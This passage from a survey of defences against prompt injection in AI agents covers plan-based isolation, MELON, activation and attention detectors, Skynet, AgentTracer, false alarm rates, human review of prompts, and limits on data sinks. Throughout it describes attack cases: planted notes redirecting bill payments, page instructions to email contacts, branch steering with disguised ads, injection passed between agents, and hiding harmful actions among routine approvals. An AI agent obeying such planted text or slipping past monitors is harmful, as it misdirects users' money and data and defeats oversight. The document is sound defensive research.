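Many useful tasks require an agent to base decisions on outside text, which contradicts PlanGuard's assumption that such text should have no influence when there is no attack. Suppose a user asks an agent to fix a printer by following the manufacturer's repair guide. An isolated planner can predict that the agent will open the guide, but it can't predict the steps inside because it has no access to the text. If the steps include installing a new driver and restarting the print service, PlanGuard may block both because their tools aren't in the reference set. The planner can't distinguish these steps from a malicious one that somebody has added to the guide.

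A planner can prepare for some actions that depend on outside data. *SecPO* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to check the rating of some newly bought shoes and, if it is below 4.0, to buy another pair for no more than $100. The agent finds a rating of 3.2 and buys a pair rated 4.4 for $80.49. Because the request contains the condition and both possible outcomes, a planner could list the search and purchase tools in advance, though not the product.

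*AutoDojo* sorts requests by how much they leave open. Some specify everything, such as a change of address that includes the new address. Others specify the action but leave out a value, such as a request to pay the bill in a certain file. The most open requests don't specify the action, as when a user asks an agent to do everything on an online to-do list.

The most open requests were the most vulnerable to attack. With no defence, the standard attack on GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 87.5% of these cases, compared with at most 63.9% for each of the other two kinds of request. Progent and DRIFT, which both restrict the agent to actions derived from the request, kept attack success at or below 11% for all three kinds. For many of the most open requests, they allowed only tools that read information, which blocks the attacker's action but also any action on the to-do list that changes something.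 With no attack, DRIFT reduced the share of tasks completed by 18 percentage points on GPT-4o-mini and 25 on Claude Haiku 4.5, while Progent reduced it by at most 7.

A monitor could instead allow changes to the plan that come from a source the user chose. *AgentWatcher* includes rules that treat an instruction as harmless if the task requires it or if it comes from the source the user named. For instance, if the user asks the agent to read an email from Alice, the monitor doesn't treat instructions in that email as an injection. These rules would let an agent follow the repair guide, but they would also let through instructions planted by anyone who could edit the guide or get into Alice's account.

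### Plan-based defences on open-ended tasks

Older benchmarks make plan-based defences look more practical than they are. Li and colleagues found that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks require the agent to change its plan. All 60 tasks in AgentDyn require such a change, and each includes at least one helpful instruction from a third party, such as a message from a shop that asks the user to verify an account with a code sent by email. AgentDyn's tasks take about 7 steps on average, compared with 3.5 in AgentDojo.

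The table gives their results for agents built on GPT-4o.

| Defence | What it does | Tasks completed, no attack | Attack success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 53.3% | 37.8% |
| Tool Filter | Removes tools that seem irrelevant to the request | 8.3% | 4.2% |
| CaMeL | Turns the request into a fixed program | 0% | 0% |
| Progent | Writes access rules and updates them | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| DRIFT | Makes an initial plan and checks departures from it | 30.0% | 0.8% |

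Tool Filter often removed tools that the agent later needed. CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind that partly inspired Chrome's critic, couldn't adapt its program to what the agent found. Progent had difficulty writing accurate rules for the larger sets of tools, and its errors accumulated over long runs. The agent remained more useful with DRIFT because DRIFT can approve some departures from its plan.

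A low attack success rate means little if the agent does almost nothing. Dongol makes the same point about relative security, since a monitor that denies every call automatically satisfies the definition.

The test was harsh in that Li and colleagues told the agents to finish their tasks without asking the user for confirmation, because the agents otherwise kept stopping to ask. In practice, a user could approve an action that the plan had left out. Still, the loss of usefulness is even harder to justify with newer models. Without a defence, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 72% of the tasks and followed fewer than 1% of the standard attacks, but with Tool Filter it completed none of the tasks.

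Some other approaches kept more of the agent's usefulness. *SecPO* trains the model itself to resist injections, and its version of Qwen3.6-27B completed 43 of the 60 tasks, as many as the original model. *ROPE* (2026) checks where the values in a tool call came from. On requests that left out only a value, it completed 44.2% of tasks, compared with 24.2% for DRIFT, and kept attack success at 0.6%. Every defence had trouble with requests that left the action open, but AgentDyn has only eight of these, and none of the four agent models in the test completed three of them.

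### Limited answers from untrusted text

Isolation can be partial. In *Trident*, the planner never reads an untrusted email, but it can send restricted questions about the email to another model that has no tools. These might be whether the email contains an invoice, or which of three approved vendors sent it. The planner can pass longer text, such as a draft reply, to a tool but can't read it.

An ordinary program measures how much information each answer could give the planner. A yes-or-no answer counts as 1 bit, and a choice between three vendors as log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. The administrator sets a limit of β bits on answers and σ bits on feedback, such as whether a tool call succeeded. With everything else held fixed, an attacker can then choose between at most 2^(β+σ) sequences of actions. If both limits are zero, which is complete isolation, only one sequence is possible, so the attacker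 can't affect the agent's actions.

The limit is loose for realistic tasks. The median run used 19 to 26 bits for answers and 5 to 10 for feedback, depending on the model. With 24 bits, almost 17 million sequences are possible, and a single bit is enough for an attack if it determines whether the agent takes a safe action or a harmful one that the rules permit. The main experiments set the limits too high to have an effect, so Trident's results come from the sealed text, its access rules and the user's approvals.

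The experiments used a new benchmark, ReplanInject, in which 43 of the 45 tasks leave part of the plan to outside content. Trident completed 54% to 74% of the tasks under attack, depending on the model, while CaMeL completed about 9%. No attack succeeded against CaMeL, and none succeeded against Trident if the user rejected every approval request that showed the attacker's action. If the user approved everything, 3.4% to 4.8% of attacks against Trident succeeded.

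With GPT-4.1, CaMeL completed only 116 of 1,215 runs, and its fixed plan was just one of the reasons. In 574 runs, it blocked a call for depending on untrusted data, even though the call contained nothing from the attacker. In another 377, the model that reads the data failed to extract what the program needed.

Trident had the most difficulty with the 18 tasks in which outside content determines what actions to take, completing only 22% to 41% of them under attack. When the user approved every request, 148 of the 175 successful attacks were on these tasks. Three further tasks told the agent only where to look, as in "do what this email says". Attacks on these succeeded 14% to 28% of the time when the user approved every request. *Trident* concludes that no policy can always distinguish the user's wishes from the attacker's in such cases, because the user has asked the agent to do whatever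 the email says.

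## Testing what caused an action

A plan-based check evaluates whether an action suits the user's request. In the electricity bill example, a payment suits the request, so the attack passes the check. A causal test examines whether the agent would have taken the same action without part of its context.

### Removing the text or removing the request

One version of the test removes the untrusted text and keeps the user's request. If the agent no longer takes the action, the action depended on the text. The other removes the request and keeps the text. If the agent still takes the action, the text was enough to produce it.

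Suppose a user asks for a summary of a web page, and the page contains an instruction to email the user's contacts to a stranger. An agent that obeys the page would not send the email if it hadn't read the page, but would probably still send it if it read the page without any request from the user. Both tests point to the page as the cause, and neither requires judging whether the email looks suitable.

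The electricity bill is a harder case. The table shows what the agent would probably do when parts of its context are missing, assuming neither email asks for a payment.

| What the agent has | Likely action |
| --- | --- |
| Request, real bill and planted note | Pays 84 euros to the attacker |
| Request and real bill | Pays 84 euros to the supplier |
| Request and planted note | Pays nothing, because it has no amount |
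| Real bill and planted note | Pays nothing, because nobody asked |

Removing the note shows its effect on the account number. But removing the real bill also changes the action, and the bill is not an attack. *AgentTracer* (Yao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) raises this objection to methods that remove pieces of context one at a time, because such methods also flag legitimate steps and results as suspicious when they influence the action. ActGuard scores passages by their effect on the choice of tool, so it needs a second model to decide which influential passages are injections.

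Chance is another problem. Two runs from the same context can end differently, so one changed outcome doesn't prove that the missing text mattered.

### MELON

Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *MELON*, built a detector that removes the request. They assume that a successful injection makes the agent's next action a depend almost entirely on the tool results:

P(a | request, earlier actions, tool results) ≈ P(a | tool results).

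In a harmless run the left side should be much larger, since the agent would have little reason to act without the request. MELON tests this at every step:

1. The agent proposes its next tool call, and the program holds it.
2. The same model runs again with all the tool results so far, but without the user's request or the agent's earlier actions. A neutral prompt tells it to summarise the material and follow any instructions it finds there.
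3. MELON adds any tool calls from this masked run to a list.
4. It compares the agent's proposed call with every call on the list, using a model that measures similarity in meaning. For emails it compares only the recipients, and for payments the recipient and the amount.
5. If the similarity exceeds 0.8, MELON stops the run before the call takes effect.

MELON keeps the list because the two runs can reach the planted task at different times. The agent may finish the user's task first, while the masked run has no other task and starts on the planted one immediately. MELON raises an alarm only when it finds a match, not at every masked tool call, because many planted instructions fail to influence the agent, and stopping those runs would leave the user's task unfinished for no benefit.

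Zhu and colleagues tested MELON on the 629 original AgentDojo cases. The table shows the results for GPT-4o. The two columns measured under attack are averages over four attack templates.

| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 80.4% | 69.1% | 16.1% |
| Repeating the user's request | 83.5% | 77.9% | 9.2% |
| MELON | 68.0% | 58.8% | 0.2% |
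| MELON and repeated request | 76.3% | 68.7% | 0.3% |

Against the most effective attack template, MELON cut attack success from 51.0% to 0.95%. It also cut the share of tasks completed from 54.1% to 32.9%, partly because an alarm ends the whole run, including the user's task. MELON compares only the tool calls from its two runs. When Zhu and colleagues also compared the accompanying text, attack success rose to 17.3%, because the two runs often explained the same call in different words.

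MELON roughly doubles the number of model calls, though the masked run can take place in parallel and so adds little delay.

The researchers also examined 66 attacks that MELON had missed. In 73% of them, the attack worked through the agent's reply alone, for instance by talking the user into an expensive purchase, and MELON doesn't compare replies. In another 15%, the masked run looked up information that the agent already had, so the tool calls didn't match. In the rest, the agent invented information or called tools that didn't exist.

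### A bill that asks to be paid

With no attack present, MELON raised a false alarm on 9.3% of user tasks. Zhu and colleagues argue that all of these were real security risks, because the users had told the agent to carry out unverified instructions from outside sources, such as everything on an online to-do list.

That description fits the to-do list, but another of their examples is an ordinary bill. The user asks the agent to pay a bill saved in a file, and the bill requests a transfer to a certain account. In the masked run, the agent reads the same request and makes the same transfer, so MELON stops a payment the user asked for.

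MELON's response to the electricity bill would therefore depend on how the emails are worded. If the bill only states the amount due and the note only states the new account number, the masked run contains no instruction to follow and pays nobody. The agent's payment to the attacker then matches nothing in the masked run, so MELON allows it. If the bill says "please pay", the masked run may well pay 84 euros to the newer account, and MELON would stop the attack. But it would stop a legitimate payment to the supplier for the same reason, so the alarm gives no evidence of which account is right.

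The gap exists partly because Zhu and colleagues study attacks that redirect the agent to a new task, which they distinguish from attacks that alter information and leave the task in place. Criteria manipulation falls into the same gap, because a spam filter with manipulated criteria still gives a verdict only when someone has asked for one.

The paper includes a mathematical guarantee, which applies to a version with n masked runs, each with a different neutral prompt. This version averages the similarity scores and raises an alarm if the average exceeds a threshold θ. If the expected score for a harmless action is μ, and μ is below θ, the chance of a false alarm is at most

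exp(−2n(θ − μ)²).

With μ = 0.3, θ = 0.5 and n = 100, the bound on the false alarm rate is e⁻⁸, or about 0.03%. A similar bound covers missed attacks. Both bounds assume that the runs are independent and that the expected score is on the correct side of the threshold. The second assumption probably fails for a bill that contains a request for payment, because most masked runs would make the payment. Adding more runs would then make a false alarm more certain.

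### Activation changes

A defender with access to the model's internals can look for a change of task without rerunning the agent. Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024) proposed this in *Get my drift?*, where they compared a model's activations before and after it read outside text. They define task drift as any departure from the user's instructions caused by that text.

Their method first gives the model the user's task alone and records the activations at the last token. It then gives the model the task together with the outside text and records them again. The difference is the activation delta:

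Δ = Act(task and text) − Act(task).

A linear classifier learns to separate deltas for clean text from deltas for text with an added instruction. Most experiments also prompted the model to list the requests it was about to carry out, which was meant to strengthen the signal. The model never wrote the list, so the check needs no generated text.

Abdelnabi and colleagues built more than 500,000 examples, mostly from questions paired with Wikipedia paragraphs. The injected instructions in the training data were harmless, such as trivia questions, while the test data included malicious requests and attempts to break a model's safety rules. On six open models with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters, the best classifiers had AUCs of at least 0.99. On a harder private collection, with long documents, several languages and subtler wording, the activation classifier for one of these models had an AUC of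 0.934, compared with 0.728 for Meta's Prompt Guard and 0.959 for a commercial classifier. Retraining on similar data raised the activation classifier's AUC to 0.989.

The classifier responds to more than the topic of the text. In one test, the clean passages contained the same questions as the attacked ones, but as a natural part of the prose ("you may be wondering…") instead of as a demand on the model. Classifiers using the model's early layers did little better than guessing (AUC around 0.6), but those using later layers reached 0.99.

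This still does not test what caused an action, because the signal was about equally strong whether the model carried out the injected instruction or ignored it. The signal seems to detect that the model has noticed an instruction, which is useful for screening but does little to predict what the agent will do. Harmless instructions also count as drift, so an agent that follows a repair guide at the user's request would probably set off an alarm. The note about the bank account probably would not, because it states facts, as the clean training examples did.

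In tests by Jia and colleagues, activations did not give earlier warning of the agent's decision than its written reasoning did. Across five settings, the difference in AUC between classifiers that read activations and classifiers that counted words ranged from −0.07 to +0.03, and none was statistically significant.

When trained on other user tasks, both kinds of classifier predicted compliance with AUCs of only 0.64 to 0.80, even at the moment the agent read the injection. Perfect knowledge of each situation's risk would have given 0.83 to 0.99. *Get my drift?* reports near-perfect scores for recognising an instruction, but these evidently don't carry over to predicting whether the agent will obey it.

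### Attention to the original instruction

Another internal signal is attention, the weight a model gives each earlier token when it produces the next one. The Focus Score, from a 2025 detector by Hung and colleagues, measures how much of this weight goes to the original instruction. A low score suggests that the model is following other text instead.

Liu and colleagues found that their criteria manipulation attack also lowered the Focus Score on spam filtering, toxic comments and film reviews, even though the model goes on doing the task it was given. The score fell less than under goal hijacking, but it still distinguished clean inputs from attacked ones.

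This is some of the best evidence that criteria manipulation leaves a trace a detector could use. However, it comes from single verdicts by a classifier, not from agents that read dozens of tool results, whose attention to the original request may drift even without an attack. The attack also appends roughly 200 tokens of text that the clean inputs lacked. Any extra text might draw some attention away, so a comparison with harmless additions of the same length would be more convincing.

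### Learning what normal runs look like

Some detectors examine the overall pattern of a run instead of a single action. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SKYNET*, trained one only on harmless runs, so it needs no examples of attacks. It flags any run that differs too much from the harmless ones.

Skynet turns the log of a run into a graph. Each step is a node, labelled with the agent's role, the kind of action, the tool used and whether the step succeeded. Links between nodes record the order of steps, which agent delegated work to which, and where data went.

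Two neural networks then convert the graph into a list of numbers, one using the labels and the other the pattern of links. To train them, Skynet creates altered copies of each harmless run. Some changes are harmless too, such as swapping two independent steps. Others break one pattern found in normal runs, for example by giving a step to an agent with the wrong role, taking data from an unexpected source, deleting a handover or extending a loop of retries. The networks learn to give the harmless copies numbers close to the original's and the other copies numbers far from it.

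Finally, Skynet groups the harmless runs into 150 clusters. A new run G, which the networks represent as z(G), gets the score

S(G) = minₖ ‖z(G) − cₖ‖²,

where cₖ is the centre of cluster k. This is the squared distance to the nearest kind of normal run. Suppose that z(G) is a single number, the clusters are centred on 2 and 10, and the alarm threshold is 4. A run at 3 has a score of 1 and passes. A run at 6 has a score of 16 and sets off the alarm, whether it is an attack or a legitimate task that nobody has given the agent before.

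The training data were 4,494 harmless runs in three simulated settings: household chores, science experiments and online shopping. On 562 further runs from the same settings, Skynet raised five false alarms, a rate of 0.89%. The table gives its detection rates at the same threshold.

| Test collection | Abnormal runs | Share flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent-SafetyBench, unsafe behaviour | 111 | 100% |
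| AgentErrorBench, errors without an attacker | 200 | 100% |
| ATBench, attacks and errors | 497 | 82.7% |
| All three | 808 | 89.4% |

Skynet flagged 57 (74%) of the 77 runs that ATBench labels as indirect prompt injection. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that these runs are among those that most resemble normal work, and suggest adding checks that read the content.

The perfect scores may overstate how well Skynet detects abnormal runs. The harmless runs came from one source and the abnormal ones from three others, so Skynet may partly have learned to recognise the source. An older detector, GUARDIAN, also caught every abnormal run in the first two collections, with fewer false alarms than Skynet, but it caught only 18% of those in ATBench. This suggests the first two collections were easy to tell apart from the training data. A stronger test would include harmless runs from the same collections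 as the attacks.

The same problem affects the false positive rate. The 0.89% applies to new runs of familiar kinds of task, and Zhang and colleagues assume that developers have a representative set of harmless runs. If an agent that normally pays bills and answers email files its first insurance claim, it will use different tools in a different order, and the run may be far from every cluster. Using many clusters helps with variety already in the training data. In a separate experiment, detection fell from 94.8% to 65.6% with one cluster instead of 150. But adding clusters doesn't help with tasks missing from the training data. Developers could retrain Skynet after each new task, provided they first made sure that the new runs were harmless.

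The electricity bill attack poses the opposite problem, because the agent searches the mailbox, makes a payment and reports back, as it does every month. Skynet's graph would record the same steps, tools and flow of data from mailbox to payment. The account number differs, but it is not among the labels the paper describes.

Skynet can score a run after each new step, typically in about a tenth of a second or less, so it could raise an alarm before the run ends. The alarm wouldn't identify the cause, because Skynet is designed to apply the same rule to attacks and honest failures. Someone would still have to investigate which had occurred.

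### Working backwards from the damage

AgentTracer, a tracing system from Yao and colleagues, starts from a tool call that someone already knows is suspicious, such as a file deletion, and searches the logs for the text that led to it.

In the paper's main example, a user asks an agent to download a software release and upload it to a code repository. The release page contains a planted instruction. While doing the user's task, the agent also registers an attacker's access key, reads the user's email, verifies the account and clears its own memory. An auditor may notice only the last of these steps. Tracing data shared between tool calls wouldn't help much, because clearing the memory takes no input from the earlier steps. The agent's reasoning can connect the steps, since it records why the agent made each call.

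AgentTracer works as follows:

1. It finds the suspicious call in the logs and goes back to the user request that came before it.
2. A language model reads the agent's reasoning and links each successful tool call to the information that prompted it.
3. AgentTracer works out what the request permits, using a set of general rules about supporting steps. Sending a file, for example, may first require finding and opening it.
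4. It checks each call's action, target and conditions against those permissions and marks the calls that don't fit.
5. Starting from the suspicious call, it follows the marked calls backwards. If they lead to outside content, it reports that content as the source of the injection. Otherwise it doesn't blame an injection.

Yao and colleagues mixed 600 logs of successful attacks, half from AgentDyn and half from InjecAgent, with five months of ordinary logs from a Codex environment. The ordinary logs held 1,800 requests and 9,000 tool calls, or about 3,000 ordinary calls for every call in a typical attack. AgentTracer identified 97% of the attacks as injections, and in 94.2% of cases it found the exact log line where the planted text had entered. It was correct for 93.6% of the calls it attributed to the attacker, and it found about 90% of the attacker's calls.

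Across 100 attacks, AgentTracer found the entry point 94% of the time, compared with 76% for the best of five existing tracing methods and 70% for Codex when asked to investigate the logs directly.

These figures can't be compared with MELON's or Skynet's detection rates, because AgentTracer was given the suspicious call in advance. Every suspicious call in these tests came from a real attack, so the results don't show how often AgentTracer would blame an injection for an agent's own mistake. A smaller test on 100 logs without attacks gives some indication, with AgentTracer wrongly marking 13 of 369 legitimate steps (3.5%). Another 25 steps departed from the user's request even though nobody had attacked the agent. AgentTracer would wrongly report an attack only if such steps formed a path from outside content to the suspicious call.

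The method needs the agent's reasoning, which many developers can't obtain for commercial models. When the researchers linked calls by their order in time instead, the method found 74% of entry points, down from 91%, and recovered 59% of the attacker's calls, down from 90%.

Tracing doesn't have to be as fast as detection during a run, and it can use the whole log, including the consequences. It can't prevent the original harm, but it can limit further harm. In the repository example, the auditor learns about the attacker's key and can revoke it. Tracing also suits attacks that lie dormant in an agent's memory between sessions, where no single run contains all the evidence. In an early test on 45 such cases, AgentTracer found the entry point more than 85% of the time, though Yao and colleagues consider the sample too small for a general conclusion.

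In the electricity bill example, the investigation might begin weeks later, when the supplier sends a reminder. AgentTracer would probably not mark the payment as suspicious. Its rules let a file supply the payee and amount when the user asks the agent to pay the bill in that file, and they may well give the same permission to a mailbox that the agent has to search for a bill. With no marked call to follow, AgentTracer would report no injection. A person reading the same log could still find the sentence in which the agent chose the newer account number, trace the number to the email it came from, and delete any copy of it from the agent's memory before the next bill arrives.

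## False alarms, and the case for limiting damage

Researchers usually test detectors on datasets in which attacks are common. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, audited eleven such evaluations and found that attacks or other anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test cases. An agent that pays bills and answers email will probably face attacks far less often, so most of the alarms may be false even if the detector rarely flags harmless runs.

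### Alarms when attacks are rare

Two calculations illustrate the problem. They use assumed attack rates and are not measurements.

Suppose that 1 run in 1,000 contains an attack. A detector catches 83% of attacks and flags 2.5% of harmless runs, which are the rates Meta reported for its trace monitor AlignmentCheck on a private dataset. In 100,000 runs:

- 100 runs contain an attack, and the detector flags 83 of them;
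- 99,900 runs are harmless, and the detector flags about 2,498 of them.

Only about 3% of the alarms are correct. The general formula for this share, known as precision, is

precision = πD / (πD + (1 − π)F),

where π is the share of runs with an attack, D is the detection rate and F is the false positive rate.

Repeated checks make a false alarm more likely. If each check has a 1.5% false positive rate and errors are independent, a harmless run with 20 checks has about a 26% chance (1 − 0.985²⁰) of at least one false alarm. Real errors are probably not independent, because a detector that wrongly flags one email from a supplier is likely to wrongly flag the next. Fewer runs would then have false alarms, but those runs would have several each.

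Abbasi and colleagues ran AlignmentCheck's published prompt on recorded AgentDojo runs, using two different models as the monitor. They then calculated what AlignmentCheck's precision would be if 2% of runs were hijacked, 20 times the attack rate in the first illustration.

| Model | Hijacked runs flagged | Harmless runs flagged | Precision at a 2% attack rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 90.0% | 17.3% | 9.6% |
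| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 88.3% | 3.8% | 32.0% |

The 32% is uncertain (95% confidence interval 20% to 59%), and it fell to 5.4% on a synthetic collection that included harmless runs chosen to be difficult. The precision of a simple detector that Abbasi and colleagues trained themselves also depended on the mix of harmless runs. At the same attack rate, it was 11.7% with only ordinary harmless runs and 3.9% with only difficult ones.

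Input filters have the same problem. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) tested two filters that ranked injections above harmless text almost perfectly. If one in every ten inputs were an injection, 89% and 81% of their alarms would be correct, but if one in 1,000 were, 7.0% and 3.8% would be.

### Four responses to an alarm

A detector with low precision can still be worth using. The first illustration has about 30 false alarms for each correct one, so responding to every alarm is worthwhile if each attack stopped saves more than about 30 times the cost of a false alarm. For the 84-euro electricity payment, the break-even cost is about 2.80 euros per false alarm. Whether a false alarm costs less than that depends on whether the system responds by blocking the action, letting the agent replan, asking the user, or recording the alarm for review.

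A false alarm does the most harm when it ends the run, as MELON's alarms do, because the user loses the whole task. *Passing the Test You Trained On* recommends measuring false positives on the agent's own tool results and calculating how many tasks they would block, since a detector's errors on ordinary prose don't predict its errors on tool results.

Letting an agent replan after an alarm is less disruptive than ending its session. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an "auto mode" in which a classifier checks proposed actions and gives the agent a reason for each refusal. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the system wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by Anthropic employees. At that rate, a session of 100 calls would have about a 33% chance of at least one false alarm if errors were independent. That would be hard to accept if each alarm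 ended the session, but in auto mode the agent usually needs only one retry after a false alarm. After three refusals in a row or 20 in total, the agent must stop and ask a person, which limits how long a manipulated agent can search for a harmful action that the classifier will allow.

Anthropic accepted more missed unauthorised actions in return for fewer false alarms. The classifier's fast first stage flagged 8.5% of ordinary calls and missed 6.6% of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user authorised. A second stage, which reasons about each flagged call, cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. The 52 actions need not have involved an outsider, so these figures don't measure how well the classifier stops planted text.

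Recording an alarm for later review interrupts nobody, and the main limit is how many alarms the reviewers can investigate. If 2% of runs were hijacked and the detection rates matched those from AgentDojo, AlignmentCheck would raise about 55 alarms per 1,000 runs with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and about 188 with Llama 3.3 70B. About 18 would be correct in each case. Review comes too late to stop the first wrong payment, but it can prevent later ones.

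Asking the user takes only a few seconds, but it protects the user only if they read the request.

### How carefully people review requests

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

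The testers may have been less careful than usual because they were not working on their own projects. Anthropic was also making the case for its own product. Ordinary users don't accept everything they see. They approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, but most of those prompts are probably for safe commands, and they reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval.

People without a software background did better in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the user's task, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants who had to approve every action accepted 40% of the prompts for these seven, compared with 46% when a model handled some of the other actions automatically.

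A third group first set standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. Participants chose "ask me" for 81% of the rules, so they decided little in advance. When prompted about out-of-task actions, they approved 67% of them.

Yan's participants may have rejected more than Anthropic's testers did because the prompts described each action in plain language and nobody saw more than 18 of them. Some participants may have wanted the extra actions. For example, nearly everyone approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight.

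Poor review also contributes to real incidents. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found problems with user review in 105 of 290 incident reports. In 80 of these, actions had run with automatic approval, which some users had turned on to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but didn't make its effect clear. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when short of time.

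Sending a reviewer more requests can therefore make a system less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulated a reviewer who is reliable for a set number of requests and then gets steadily worse. With a capacity of 25 requests, 57% of dangerous actions got through when the reviewer saw every action, compared with 42% when the reviewer saw only the riskiest-looking 64%. An attacker could exploit this by burying one harmful action among many routine ones. The simulation's result follows from the assumed pattern of fatigue, which Turan did not measure in people.

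In Anthropic data cited by *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), experienced users approved more actions automatically but also interrupted their agents more often, so experience doesn't only make people careless.

If users rejected wrong payments as rarely as Anthropic's testers rejected dangerous commands, the break-even cost of a false alarm in the electricity example would fall from 2.80 euros to about 0.38 euros. A more informative prompt might help. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an action may not be in the action itself. A prompt to pay 84 euros to a certain account looks normal, but the user would have a reason to check if it also said that the account was new and that its number came from an unsigned email.

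### Limiting where data can go

Detectors miss some attacks and people overlook some warnings, so some developers focus more on limiting what a deceived agent can do. OpenAI compares an agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. The employer expects some customers to lie, so a separate system caps the refunds the worker can give.

OpenAI applies this idea through source-and-sink analysis. An attacker needs both a source, which is a way to influence the agent, and a sink, which is an ability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. In the electricity bill example, the mailbox is the source and the payment tool is the sink. A developer who can't make the mailbox trustworthy can still restrict the payment tool.

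OpenAI's Safe Url protects one kind of sink. When an agent opens a web address, the site's owner receives the full address. Planted text could lead the agent to put private information in the address, and the attacker could then read it in the site's logs. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains the check:

1. A separate crawler builds an index of public web addresses, without access to users' conversations.
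2. Before the agent opens an address automatically, the system looks for that exact address in the index.
3. If the address is there, the agent can open it, since a public address is unlikely to contain this user's data.
4. If not, the system tells the agent to try another site or warns the user.

A list of reputable sites would protect less, because many of them redirect visitors elsewhere. It would also block many legitimate pages, and OpenAI worries that frequent false warnings would train people to click through them. The check covers only leaks through the address itself and doesn't establish that the page is trustworthy.

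Google's Chrome limits which origins (roughly, websites as the browser identifies them) its agent can use. In the design Parker describes, a gating function decides which origins are relevant to the task and puts them into two sets. The agent can only read from origins in the first set, but it can also click and type on those in the second. An agent comparing recipes could read a food blog and fill a basket at a supermarket, but it couldn't open the user's webmail unless the gating function approved it. Like the User Alignment Critic, the gating function is never given untrusted web content. The version first released in Chrome was simpler and tracked only the second set.

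Chrome also asks for confirmation before the agent visits certain sensitive sites, such as banks, or signs in with a saved password. The check for sensitive sites uses a fixed list. The pause before purchases, payments and messages depends partly on a model detecting that the agent is about to take one of these actions. Neither company's posts report how many tasks these limits prevent agents from completing.

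### A program written before the agent reads anything

CaMeL restricts the whole sequence of actions. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, explain how it divides the work:

1. A planning model reads the user's request and the tool descriptions, and writes a program that contains every tool call the task may need.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program.
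3. When the program needs a fact from an email or web page, a second model extracts it. This model has no access to the tools.
4. The interpreter records where each value came from. Before each tool call, it checks the values against security policies, such as a rule against sending private data to someone who may not read it.

The planning model never sees the emails, so planted text can't add a tool call to the program. This property is called control-flow integrity.

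Agents protected by CaMeL complete fewer tasks. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five models on 112 industrial tasks in which one agent delegates work to others. CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. *SecureClaw* (2026) found that CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks in the original AgentDojo, but when there was no attack it completed only 29 of the 97 user tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw's design. CaMeL also needs more computation. *CapLite* (2026) measured 93,700 tokens per run with CaMeL and 28,000 without a defence.

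CaMeL's guarantee can fail when several agents work together, even if each one uses it. In one test by Peters-Gill and colleagues, a coordinating agent copied text from a database into its instructions to a second agent. The second agent's planner treated those instructions as coming from the user, including a planted request to email job applicants' details to an outsider. In a version of AgentDojo adapted for several agents, protecting each agent separately with CaMeL cut the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. Every attack that still succeeded passed from one agent to another in this way. The researchers then sent instructions and data through separate channels, which stopped all the attacks but lowered completion on the industrial tasks by a further 3.2 points.

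Most of this benefit went to older models. Even without CaMeL, the attacks never succeeded against GPT-5.5 and succeeded only 1.5% of the time against Claude Fable 5. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that stronger attacks might succeed more often.

### Steering an agent within a fixed plan

Agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen are harder to protect in this way, because they normally choose each click after seeing what has changed. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) adapted CaMeL to such agents by having the planner write branches in advance for many possible screens. Each plan is a program that uses a vision model to describe the current screen, checks the description against an expected condition (such as whether a cookie banner is visible), and follows the matching branch. The plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about 5 and 4 for CaMeL's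 plans on AgentDojo.

The researchers identified 109 desktop tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could complete without this protection. With it, Claude completed 31 of them (28%) using one plan, and 62 (57%) when a task counted as completed if any of five plans worked. The second figure applies only if someone can pick out the plan that works. Both figures probably exaggerate the loss a little, because the unprotected agent had already succeeded at every selected task but might have failed some of them on a second attempt.

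The fixed plan stopped outsiders from adding actions, but not from influencing which branch the agent took. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. An attacker changes something on the screen so that the vision model gives a false answer, and the program then follows a branch that suits the attacker. In one test, an advertisement was made to look like a cookie notice. The plan already included a step for dismissing cookie notices, so the agent clicked on the advertisement and went to a website the attacker had chosen.

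The attacker has to predict what the plan contains. That is easy for routine steps such as handling cookie notices, which appear in almost any browsing task. A specific action such as a bank transfer would be harder to exploit, because the attacker might have to cause several false answers in the right order.

Foerster and colleagues tried two defences, comparing the screen with the page's underlying code and asking a second model to check the first. Attacks got past both. Broader checks caught more kinds of attack but also flagged more harmless pages. The researchers left out CaMeL's security policies, which would be difficult to apply here. A policy can restrict a command to send an email, but the same click command could log in, delete a file or open a malicious site.

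### Harmful actions inside the limits

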